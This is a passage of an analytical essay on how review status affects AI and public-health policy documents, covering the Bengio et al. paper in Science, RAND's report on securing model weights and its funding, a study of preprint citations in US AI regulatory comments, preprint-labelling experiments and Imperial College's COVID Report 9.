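*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* warns that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems that plan and act by themselves. Its 24 authors, who include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, posted the preprint in late October 2023, days before the British government's first AI Safety Summit. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, more than six months after that summit and just before the next one in Seoul.

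| | Preprint, October 2023 | *Science* version, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 24 | 25, with Trevor Darrell added |
| References | 59 | 95 in the authors' own copy |
| Existing regulation | Nothing comparable to the rules for medicines or nuclear energy | Promising first steps, but far too little |
| Outside testing | Regulators get access to advanced models before release | Outside auditors get full access from the start of development |
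| Burden of proof | Not discussed | Developers must show that the risks are acceptable |
| Advance commitments | Companies promise specific safety measures if a model shows specific dangerous abilities | The same, plus government rules that tighten automatically as abilities grow |
| The most capable future models | Governments should be ready to license or pause development | Governments should be ready to license or halt it, and to limit the models' autonomy |
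| Research budgets | At least a third for safety and ethical use | The same |
| Competing interests | No statement | A statement covering company and government roles |

After peer review, the journal version proposes more requirements than the preprint did. The largest addition is the safety case, a structured argument used in aviation and medical devices, in which a company has to show that its product is safe enough. Tests can miss dangers. If a regulator has to prove that a product is dangerous, a test that finds no danger counts in the company's favour, but a company that has to prove safety can't rely on that result alone.

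The journal version also makes one claim much easier to check. The preprint claims that technology companies have enough cash to make the largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and cites a page of Alphabet's annual report. That page gives Alphabet's cash but not the cost of a training run. In the journal version, Bengio and colleagues give both figures. Alphabet held $113.8 billion at the end of 2022, and training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, or more than $100 million for the whole process. A run 1,000 times larger would therefore use between 44% and 88% of Alphabet's cash. The claim is correct, but the top of its range is much more extreme than the preprint's wording suggests.

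Review did not change the request for a third of research budgets, and neither version explains why the fraction should be a third. A quarter or a half would fit the rest of the argument equally well.

It is hard to tell how much of this was the journal's doing. The article was a Policy Forum, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, which carries the publisher's press release. Policy Forums are short commentaries, and journals often let an editor decide whether to send commentary to outside referees. Oxford's repository labels the article "Peer reviewed", and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has a similar label on its entry for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Universities may apply such labels to most things that appear in a refereed journal, so the labels are weak evidence that this article was peer reviewed. Oxford also gives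 an acceptance date of 9 September 2023, which is probably a mistake because the preprint was not yet online.

Some of the changes can be explained without peer review. Between the two versions, President Biden signed his executive order on AI and the Bletchley summit produced a declaration, so the authors had to acknowledge some progress. They also cite research from as late as April 2024 and a web page they accessed on 1 May, less than three weeks before publication.

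The clearest gain from journal publication is probably the competing-interests statement, which journals routinely require. The preprint's first page lists Shai Shalev-Shwartz under the Hebrew University and Gillian Hadfield under the University of Toronto and two research institutes. The later statement discloses that Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and that Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. These facts don't refute anything in the paper, but they help an official decide how far to trust it, and they weren't in the preprint.

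Some of the credibility that people attribute to peer review also comes from the authors' prestige, and the preprint carried the same names as the published article. Stuart Russell, one of the authors, called the article "a consensus paper by leading experts" in a University of Oxford press release (2024). In the abstract listed by the American think tank RAND, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to manage extreme risks. Both statements can be true if the consensus is only among the 25 authors. *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress [Linkpost]*, a forum post recommending the article, says that the list of names shouldn't affect anyone's view of whether the claims are true, but will affect how policymakers read them.

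### A RAND report on stolen models

RAND is a non-profit organisation that does much of its research for the US government. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, which date from 1997 and were last revised in 2022, set out six commitments: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Researchers should consult people with different views, state their assumptions, limitations and funding, and make recommendations that follow from their findings. RAND applies the standards at the start of a project and during it, as well as to the finished text. This is an advantage over journal review, because referees see the work when it is too late to interview different people.

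The standards don't specify how many people review a report, who chooses them, or who can block its publication. RAND publishes its own reports, so its managers can presumably hold one back, and a critical reviewer would have to persuade them to do so.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND, examines how AI companies could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the values it learned in training. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the company's restrictions.

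The authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current employees of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and six from the security industry. They also listed ways to steal weights and searched for real attacks that used each one. To estimate which attackers could use which method, they asked the experts for scores, invited corrections to the draft scores, then held workshops where the experts could debate in person. The published scores are roughly the average. This procedure gave the experts several chances to catch technical mistakes well before formal review. The authors note that the interviewees sometimes disagreed significantly and did not all support every conclusion.

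RAND released an interim version of its report on securing AI model weights in 2023. VentureBeat covered it as a new research report in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* and put the number of attack methods at about 40. The final report has 38, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Journalists therefore used RAND's early version before the final one existed, much as they would use a preprint.

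Two named peer reviewers, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security and Michael Vermeer of RAND, read RAND's final report. RAND thanks them for their critique but doesn't publish it. Another RAND report on AI also names two reviewers, Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, and Sasha Romanosky, a RAND researcher. In both cases, one reviewer came from outside RAND. Naming the reviewers lets readers look up what they know and whom they have worked for.

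RAND's procedure still let through an arithmetic mistake. In the second chapter of its report, RAND estimates that running a stolen model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, "or roughly $0.0065 per word". According to a footnote, three words make about four tokens, so a thousand words are about 1,333 tokens and cost about $0.0067. The per-word figure is therefore too high by a factor of about 1,000. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument that running a stolen model is cheap, but the authors, the editors and two reviewers all missed it. It also remained after a revision in June 2024, when RAND added acknowledgements, corrected the formatting and extended an appendix.

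*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier report's work to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, which somebody can leak in a short conversation. Sella Nevo and Henry Bradley worked on both reports.

### RAND's donors and the executive order

The best-known criticism of RAND's work on AI concerns RAND's funding and connections, which peer reviewers don't normally examine. In September 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released a letter from its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz claimed that RAND apparently had "an outsized role" in drafting Executive Order 14110. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4. He also pointed out that the order contains all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott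 had made to Congress on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed it. Alstott co-wrote the report on model weights.

The order sets its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in Section 4. The number could therefore also have reached the White House through RAND's drafts, though Cruz doesn't mention the number.

Cruz based his accusation of a financial motive on personal ties and on gifts from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He said the gifts came to 16 million dollars in 2023 and that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in how the company is run. Matheny had left the trust by the time of the letter. Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, although Moskovitz was also an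 early investor in Anthropic. Cruz also argued that the order was part of a campaign of censorship, but he offered much less evidence for this than for RAND's part in the drafting.

As Cruz paraphrased it, RAND replied that it had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. RAND answers more generally in *Research Integrity*, where it promises to screen projects for conflicts of interest, require staff to disclose them, and name the funding source for published research.

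The first part of the reply is compatible with Politico's report, since an initial recommendation can be a substantial draft. An organisation that exists to advise governments should also be free to advise them. The second part is weaker than it looks, because the report on model weights attributes its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters", which doesn't identify them. The donors' own records give more detail. In October 2023, the month of the executive order, the foundation gave RAND 10.5 million dollars to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later gift of 6 million to that center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another 2.5 million in May 2025.

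None of this shows that a donor paid for a conclusion, or that any of these gifts paid for the report on model weights. But Matheny, who controlled the gifts, co-wrote the interim version, and the final version's acknowledgments list him among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is thanked in the same sentence. An outside reviewer can judge whether the recommendations follow from the interviews, but isn't well placed to ask why RAND chose this subject over another.

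RAND's review procedures may not cover its most influential work either. They are designed mainly for research and publications, and drafts for the White House aren't research or publications in the usual sense. RAND hasn't said who reviewed those drafts, if anyone did.

### The procedures side by side

The table compares six kinds of document. The times are rough, and the row for GovAI is based on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

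| Document | Who chooses the reviewers | Are reviewers anonymous? | Can review stop publication? | Are the comments public? | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprint | Nobody; a moderator checks topic and type | Moderators don't usually sign decisions | Only the moderator can refuse it | No | Days |
| GovAI paper | The authors | No, the authors thank them by name | No | Only if a reviewer publishes them, as Jeremy Howard did | Weeks |
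| RAND report | RAND | No, in the two reports above | Presumably, if RAND's managers agree | No | Months |
| National Academies report | The Academies | Until release, when their names become public | Yes, the Academies must approve the authors' response | No | Often over a year for the whole study |
| International AI Safety Report | The organisers, and governments that nominate advisers | Mostly not | The Chair has the final say | No | About a year per edition |
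| Journal article | An editor | Usually | Yes, if the editor agrees | Rarely | Months; about seven from preprint to print for the paper in *Science* |

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have the strictest procedure of the six. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) has circulated the Academies' description of it. A governing committee must first approve the question, plan and budget. It often changes them, and occasionally rejects a study because the question is badly framed. The authors then discuss their balance of views and conflicts of interest at their first meeting, before their appointments become final. Under the Academies' guidelines, the authors later receive reviewers' comments without names attached. The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report but keep the comments confidential.

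The *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley mandated, gives one person much more authority. Bengio, its Chair, "has ultimate responsibility" for the 2025 edition, although, according to a disclaimer, it doesn't represent his views or those of any contributor or government. For the 2026 edition, the organisers consulted widely and then narrowed the subject to emerging risks. In his foreword, Bengio calls the result the most rigorous assessment available. He may be right, but he is responsible for the report, and he was also lead author of the paper in *Science*.

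Other institutes have similar review processes to RAND's. RTI Press (2024), the publishing arm of a large American research institute, requires at least two reviews, by experts from inside and outside the institute, but only one for research and policy briefs. Busy officials are presumably more likely to read a brief than a full report, so they may be relying on the text that received less review.

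### Mistakes, weak reasoning and the sponsor's interest

No review procedure reliably catches small factual errors. RAND's reviewers missed an error of a factor of 1,000, and the journal that published McCabe and Castel's paper accepted the doubtful significance test in their second experiment. Reviewers have limited time and tend to spend it on the main argument. RAND's repeated consultation is probably better than a journal's two or three referees at catching errors in specialist knowledge, because several experts could correct each score.

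Reviewers should notice weak reasoning more easily, since they don't have to look anything up. The evidence here is thin but discouraging, as the unexplained one-third figure was still there when the paper appeared in *Science*. A referee might have asked Anderljung and colleagues to justify 10^26 operations, but they had already said it was only an example. Review before publication could have done little about laws that later used the number without that caveat.

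The sponsor's interest needs its own procedure. The White House budget office, OMB, requires federal agencies to consider reviewers' ties to regulated businesses and their independence from the agency. By that standard, one of RAND's two reviewers wasn't independent, because he worked for the organisation that published the report. The sponsor's interest can also enter the review criteria. On Think Tanks, a group that studies think tanks, recommends a mandatory written review, which is sensible, but one of its criteria is whether the text delivers what the contract or grant required. A think tank needs to know this, but a report can meet that criterion and still mislead other readers.

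Review also has political value. The National Research Council's *Peer-Review Practices at EPA* (2000) argues that it makes science more credible as well as better, because critics find it harder to attack a decision whose scientific basis had proper independent review. This resembles Porter's explanation of why officials like numbers. It gives regulators a good reason to prefer a National Academies report to even an equally accurate preprint, but the reason is weaker for other readers because the protection lasts only as long as the review deserves its reputation.

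### Open comment as review

Supporters of preprints can reply that public criticism is a form of review, and in some ways a better one. Anyone can take part, including people an editor would not think to ask, and everyone can read the criticism. Howard's essay on *Frontier AI Regulation* is longer and more hostile than most referees' reports, and officials could read it within days. By contrast, nobody outside RAND can see what Wallin or Vermeer criticised, or whether the authors took their advice.

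Preprints also let researchers respond to each other quickly. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, answered the "mirage" argument about emergent abilities within about three months, probably before a journal would have found referees.

Preprint authors can ignore their critics, whereas the Academies' authors have to answer their reviewers. Licensing stayed in the paper despite Howard's objections, and Sara Hooker's essay on compute thresholds came out eight months after the paper's fourth version. It is hard to find a governance preprint whose authors publicly corrected a specific claim because a reader had shown it to be wrong. Outsiders have had more success getting forecasting and epidemic models corrected because, unlike a recommendation to license AI developers, those models had code they could rerun or data they could check.

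Papers with famous authors, such as *Frontier AI Regulation*, also receive most of the open comment. A preprint by two unknown lawyers might contain a worse mistake and receive no comments, while a journal that agreed to consider it would normally have to find someone to review it.

A paper can go through both kinds of review, as the one in *Science* did. Its authors posted the preprint in time for a summit and published the journal version seven months later. They could also have published a list of the changes and the criticisms that led to them. RAND includes a one-sentence notice of what it changed in June 2024, and authors on arXiv could put a similar notice in the comments field.

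## Who cites preprints to regulators, and whether their status matters

Criticism of a preprint helps officials only if they come across both the paper and the criticism. Nobody records what officials read, but the United States keeps a public record of what people send them. When a federal agency is planning a rule, or gathering information before writing one, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. The agency must consider those comments before issuing a final rule.

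In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington examine the sources cited in 2,664 comments on AI. Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research.

### Counting the citations

Language models did some of the work behind this figure, which took several steps.

1. Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, for AI-related terms. They got 208 results and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each was closely related to AI and had led to an official response, such as guidance or a report.
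2. These dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, then removed copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, extracted each citation along with the sentence it supported.
4. Software sorted the sources into research, law, government material and websites, mostly by their web addresses. Claude searched for the 2,714 sources that these rules couldn't place, and the researchers kept the 1,355 answers in which it was highly confident. They checked 623 of those by hand and found three mistakes.
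5. The researchers looked up the research articles in scholarly databases and recorded whether each had passed peer review by the date of the comment. A preprint that a journal accepted a month later therefore counts as a preprint.

The third step was the least accurate. The researchers marked up 101 comments themselves and compared their results with Gemini's. About 80% of the links Gemini extracted were correct, and it found about 82% of the links the researchers had marked. The last step was more accurate, giving the right publication status for 169 of 180 sampled papers.

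Missing data may matter more than either kind of error. The researchers identified 5,364 citations to research, but they calculated the 41.9% preprint share from only 4,451 of them, of which 1,867 were preprints. They presumably excluded the other 913 because they couldn't establish their status. If all 913 were preprints, the share would be 52%, and if none were, it would be 35%, so preprints are common in these comments either way.

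The second step also limits what we can learn from the study about the public, because it removed about three-quarters of all the comments, and most of those removed were from individuals. The results cover fairly long submissions, largely from organisations that have the resources to write them.

### Who cites them

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in the share of preprints among their research citations, after adjusting for comment length and repeat commenters. The unadjusted share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations, but a few organisations that comment often can shift the average for their whole group.

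The estimated odds that a research citation was to a preprint were 0.47 times as high for government commenters as for businesses (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.07). This is compatible with a large difference or none, so it doesn't show that the types of commenter are alike.

Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Many of the others are recent and may still do so. When the agency received the comments, it had no way of knowing which preprints would pass peer review.

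The study doesn't separate policy proposals from ordinary machine learning research. Like a paper on image recognition, *Frontier AI Regulation* would count as a preprint if a comment linked to it on arXiv. A bare link to the copy on OpenAI's website would probably count as a website. The 41.9% is good evidence that people who write to regulators are comfortable citing unrefereed research, but much weaker evidence that they cite technical-policy preprints in particular.

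Research articles were also a minority of the 26,540 sources they cited, at 20%. Websites made up 54%, government material 19% and legal sources 6%. The preprints that the researchers could identify made up about 7% of the total.

Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. This counts against the fear that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical literature, although companies have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

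Tran and colleagues interpret the pattern using political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow a policymaker's choices, and "honest brokers", who use it to widen them. They class businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because civil society groups cite more of every kind of source. This seems too generous to civil society groups, since a campaign group can cite fifty varied sources in support of a single demand. The researchers also acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment endorses.

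### Companies and their own preprints

The most suggestive result is that businesses citing their own research cited preprints at a higher rate than civil society groups or universities did. Preprints made up 75 of 117 such citations by businesses (64.1%), 87 of 179 by civil society groups (48.6%) and 178 of 462 by universities (38.5%).

A company can show a regulator its own paper before anyone outside the company has had the power to reject it. A more innocent explanation is that company researchers need journal papers less than academics do, so more of their work may stay in preprint form. Tran and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and don't test either explanation.

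The numbers are also small, with the 75 citations making up about a tenth of the 748 research works that businesses cited in this part of the analysis. The researchers write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their table shows that 40.3% of the works businesses cited came from universities and 15.6% from businesses. Businesses stand out instead for the form their own research takes when they cite it.

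Coalition papers further complicate the measure, because a citation counts as a self-citation if any author of the cited work belongs to the commenter's organisation. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists 22 affiliations, so a citation to it by any of those organisations would count, even if the organisation's own employee had only attended a workshop.

Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 2,093 of 3,817 self-citations of all kinds, or about 55%, including links to an organisation's own website. Thirteen of them were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An agency that worries about hearing the same source repeatedly would do better to look for these organisations than to discount companies in general.

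*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* is itself a preprint, and it contains details that a careful referee might have questioned, though none seems likely to change the main finding. It uses the template of the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many refereed conference papers, and the last page still carries the template's sample dates of 2007 for receipt and 2009 for acceptance. The text puts universities' rate of citing research at 7.84 times that of businesses, while a chart puts it at 8.16. One of the main regressions lists 26 dockets instead of 40, perhaps because the others had no comments left after filtering.

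### What agencies do with comments

The study measures what regulators received, so it can't show what they read or believed. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a binding rule whose text could be compared with the comments.

In a study that Tran and colleagues review, Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it didn't change the binding text. He argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. If he is right, an agency may cite a preprint's argument in a final rule mainly to show that it considered the argument and rejected it.

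Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency and found that the regulators valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A preprint that supplies either could help a comment get attention, whether or not the preprint has been peer reviewed.

Natalie Hemmerich and colleagues found that, in comments to the Food and Drug Administration, opponents of its tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or came from people with a conflict of interest. Nobody has shown the same for AI. Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by their position on the proposed rule, so their results would not show a similar pattern even if their data contained one.

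### Another figure near 40%

Tran and colleagues report that Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne found that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, and they describe this rate as nearly identical to their own. The match is probably a coincidence, because Suh and Byrne's figure appears to describe academic publications, not policy documents.

Web of Science, an index of mostly peer-reviewed literature, lists 108 American publications from 2015 with the keywords "AI" and "policy". Three of them (2.8%) cite at least one arXiv preprint. In 2024, 580 of 1,535 did (37.8%), down from a peak of 50.4% in 2023. The European share rose from 4.8% to 38.4% over the same decade. These publications may not have reached any government.

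The two figures also have different units. Tran and colleagues count citations, while the other measure counts publications that cite at least one preprint. If ten articles have 50 references each, and four of the articles cite one preprint each, then 40% of the articles cite a preprint, but only 4 of the 500 references, or 0.8%, are preprints.

The keywords may inflate the academic figure too. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, so a search for "AI" and "policy" can pick up technical papers unrelated to government, which cite arXiv heavily. The growth since 2015 is still striking, and it suggests that academics who write about AI policy have become more used to preprints, but it doesn't show that officials have.

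### Telling readers that a paper is a preprint

An official who opens a preprint may not know what "preprint" means. Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, tested whether the label makes any difference to nonscientists.

In a sample of 200 recent preprints in psychology and the social sciences, only 27.5% stated that they were preprints, and only 15.5% that they hadn't been peer reviewed. None explained that peer review is a form of quality control. The 2020 coalition report on AI states that nobody formally refereed it as a whole, so it discloses more about its review status than most of those preprints did.

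In the first experiment, 204 people in Germany read short descriptions of five findings, such as that people dislike having nothing to do. The researchers told half of them that the findings came from preprints and the other half that they came from peer-reviewed articles. All five had in fact been published in *Nature* or *Science*. On a seven-point credibility scale, findings labelled as preprints averaged 4.09 and those labelled as peer-reviewed averaged 4.24, a gap of 0.18 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. A further test ruled out a gap as large as half a standard deviation. An American study of 466 people also found that readers treated the two as equally credible.

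Readers did respond once somebody explained what peer review is and that preprints haven't had it. In one of the later experiments the gap grew to 0.70 standard deviations. A shortened explanation also worked. Wingen and colleagues reported one other study, which found no effect, only in a supplement because many participants seemed inattentive.

The content of an explanation about preprints seems to matter more than its length. *Public understanding of preprints* notes that a brief statement that preprints lack peer review didn't lower readers' trust, but a description of the review process did. It also cites an American survey in which about 10% of people defined "preprint" as researchers do, and another 15% took it to mean preliminary evidence. Seeing a definition in a news story didn't improve their answers. In the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint*, Chelsea Ratcliff, who worked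 on such an experiment, concludes that telling people a study is a preprint "is not enough".

It isn't obvious that readers should trust all preprints less. Alice Fleerackers, who worked with Ratcliff, says in infoDOCKET's *Preprints Often Make News. Many People Don’t Know What They Are* that some "are arguably better than many journal articles". The explanation in Wingen and colleagues' experiments made people more doubtful of findings that had passed review at leading journals. It lowers trust in good and bad work alike because it contains no information about the particular paper.

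Officials may also know more than the students and online workers in these studies, and judging a licensing proposal is different from judging a finding about boredom. A more useful notice on a governance preprint would list what nobody independent has checked, such as whether the cited sources support the cost estimates, so that busy readers would know which parts need a second opinion.

### What official rules require

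American rules govern what agencies publish and rely on more than what people may send them. OMB's 2004 peer-review bulletin requires agencies to arrange peer review of influential scientific information before they disseminate it. A preprint attached to a company's comment isn't the agency's information, so the agency would normally have to arrange review only if it adopted the preprint's claims as its own.

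Presidents have also issued broader instructions. In a 2021 memorandum, President Biden committed agencies to basing decisions on the best available science and data. President Trump withdrew the memorandum in January 2025. In May he issued Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which, as Tran and colleagues summarise it, directs agencies to base decisions on reproducible and transparent science. The order's criteria also include unbiased peer review.

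These criteria can conflict. A preprint with public data and code is easier to reproduce than a refereed article with secret data, so an agency could defend relying on either one. The criteria also fit policy proposals badly, because nobody can reproduce a recommendation. An agency that took the order seriously would have to separate a preprint's empirical claims from its recommendations and apply the criteria only to the empirical claims.

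### The British paper of October 2023

The UK government arranged an internal review of *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. The paper thanks a panel of eight expert reviewers by name, but the panel couldn't stop publication. According to the acknowledgements, the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration", and the paper doesn't represent their views.

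At least five of the eight had taken part in that summer's argument over preprints. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and Sara Hooker had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, on which Irene Solaiman had given feedback. Arvind Narayanan had argued publicly against licensing. To their credit, officials therefore heard from a prominent critic as well as from the preprints' authors. But a preprint's ideas could also reach the government through a person, without anyone citing the preprint, and citation counts in Britain or America will miss such influence.

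A companion paper by the Government Office for Science (2023) drew on desk research and more than 50 experts between April and September of that year, "often with unreasonable deadlines". It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The officials may have taken the term from the preprint, but their definition is closer to the one some of Anderljung's co-authors had preferred than to the one the preprint adopted, which was based on danger to public safety.

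The discussion paper carries a notice that it isn't government policy, and neither the UK government nor its reviewers were willing to endorse it in full. The government still presented it as an achievement in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its later response to a consultation. There it claimed to have been the first in the world to formally publish its assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks, and said its reports had laid "the groundwork for an international agreement" on evaluating the science of AI safety.

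## Two unrefereed models that governments used, and "AI 2027"

Governments have used unrefereed research before, with much more at stake than a discussion paper. In March 2020, British ministers were deciding how to respond to COVID-19 while Imperial College London produced forecasts that no journal had reviewed. From 2010, politicians in several countries quoted a short paper on government debt that had not gone through normal refereeing either. Outsiders later repeated both sets of calculations, and what they found and how long it took are on record. "AI 2027", a forecast that the American vice-president says he read, also includes a model that outsiders could run.

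### What Report 9 calculated

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), which Imperial published on 16 March, compared ways of slowing the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States until there was a vaccine. The team had adapted a simulation of pandemic influenza that had passed peer review in 2005 and 2006.

1. The program creates an artificial population with realistic households, schools, workplaces and commuting distances.
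2. It introduces infections from early January 2020, at a rate that makes the simulated deaths match the real ones up to 14 March.
3. Infected people pass the virus on at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, with about a third of infections in each setting. At the start, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average, a number called R0.
4. Some infected people go to hospital, need critical care or die, at rates that depend on their age.
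5. To represent a policy, the modellers change how often people meet and run the program again. Social distancing by everyone, for example, cuts contacts outside home, school and work by 75%.

If governments took no action and people did not change their behaviour, which the team considered unlikely, 81% of people would catch the virus. About 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

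A reader can approximate the British figure without the simulation. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 0.9% of those infected would die. If 81% of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people were infected, that gives 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 474,000 deaths. Modelling schools and commuters helps in comparing policies, but the death toll depends mostly on how many people catch the virus and what share of them die. The death rate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. At those two rates, the same calculation gives about 211,000 and 737,000 deaths.

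Some inputs also had weak sources. The death rate came from an analysis of Chinese cases that was itself a preprint. The assumption that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care came from a personal communication with one professor, and the assumption that half of those would die came from clinical opinion. A referee could have objected to these figures but is unlikely to have had better ones, since they were probably the best available that week.

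Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, while suppression reduces the average number of people each case infects to below one. The table gives their results for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4.

| Strategy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | Over 30 times the supply of beds |
| Best mitigation: isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing by the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times the emergency capacity |
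| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing by everyone, closed schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years, depending on when the measures start | 1,200 to 4,900 beds, against an emergency capacity of about 5,000 |

The detailed results show that, surprisingly, adding school and university closures to the best mitigation policy would have increased deaths from roughly 260,000 to 360,000 if the measures began early. The closures postpone infections, so fewer people are immune when the restrictions end after three months and the virus returns. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020), posted in June, reproduced the model. The same group later published an article on school closures in the *BMJ*.

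Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Their model supports the claim that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. But their conclusion also requires a judgement that the ethical and economic effects of suppression were bearable, and they wrote that they had not considered these implications for either strategy.

### How far it moved the British government

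The popular account is that Report 9 caused the lockdown. The University of Cambridge wrote, in a news story about a later check of the code, that people had cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown. The dates are consistent with this account, since the government introduced advisory restrictions on the day Imperial published the report and a mandatory lockdown a week later, on 23 March.

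But the government had seen this kind of work before. By 2 March, Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020) had estimated what isolation, quarantine and school closures would achieve. A week later Steven Riley, another Imperial professor, wrote a paper arguing that the government should abandon mitigation for intense controls such as a lockdown, according to Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). On 10 March Ferguson emailed another Imperial paper to Ben Warner, an adviser in the prime minister's office. In a transcript from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson confirmed that he would not have sent it if he had thought his views were reaching the government properly.

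On 16 March, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) considered slides from the report, according to the page for Imperial College London's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID19) intervention strategies* (2020). That day SAGE advised more social distancing as soon as possible. The minutes, *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), attribute the change in advice to "accumulating data, including on NHS critical care capacity" and don't name Report 9. SAGE still regarded closing schools as one of the less effective single measures. Two days later it advised that the evidence now supported closing them nationally, according to the minutes of the *Seventeenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19* (2020).

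Ferguson and colleagues similarly wrote that they had reached their conclusion about mitigation only "in the last few days", after experience in Italy and Britain doubled the estimated demand for critical care and the health service became more certain of its limits. The simulation therefore turned new hospital data into a forecast, and a simpler model using the same data might have led to the same conclusion.

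The Inquiry's findings also suggest that the government was already late. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that, under the heading "Flawed scientific advice", the Inquiry criticises a period that lasted until 14 and 15 March, the weekend before publication. Graham Medley, who sat on SAGE, testified that it had been clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. The Inquiry concluded that the response was "too little, too late" and that earlier voluntary measures might have avoided a lockdown, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

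Report 9 probably sped up a policy change that was already under way and made it easier to defend in public. Even a few days mattered because SAGE thought on 16 March that cases might be doubling every five or six days. At that rate, a week's delay would have multiplied daily infections by between 2.2 and 2.6.

The Inquiry also presented a model's output as an established fact, even though it was a long public inquiry with none of the time pressure of March 2020. It wrote that "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected to this wording in February 2026. In the Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah summarised the complaint as one of conveying too much certainty and noted that the regulator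 wasn't questioning the Inquiry's conclusions.

### What outsiders found in the code

Ferguson's team did not release its code with the report. By 6 May, more than six weeks into the lockdown, a rewritten version was on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Jones (2020) asked fellow engineers to review it that day in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*.

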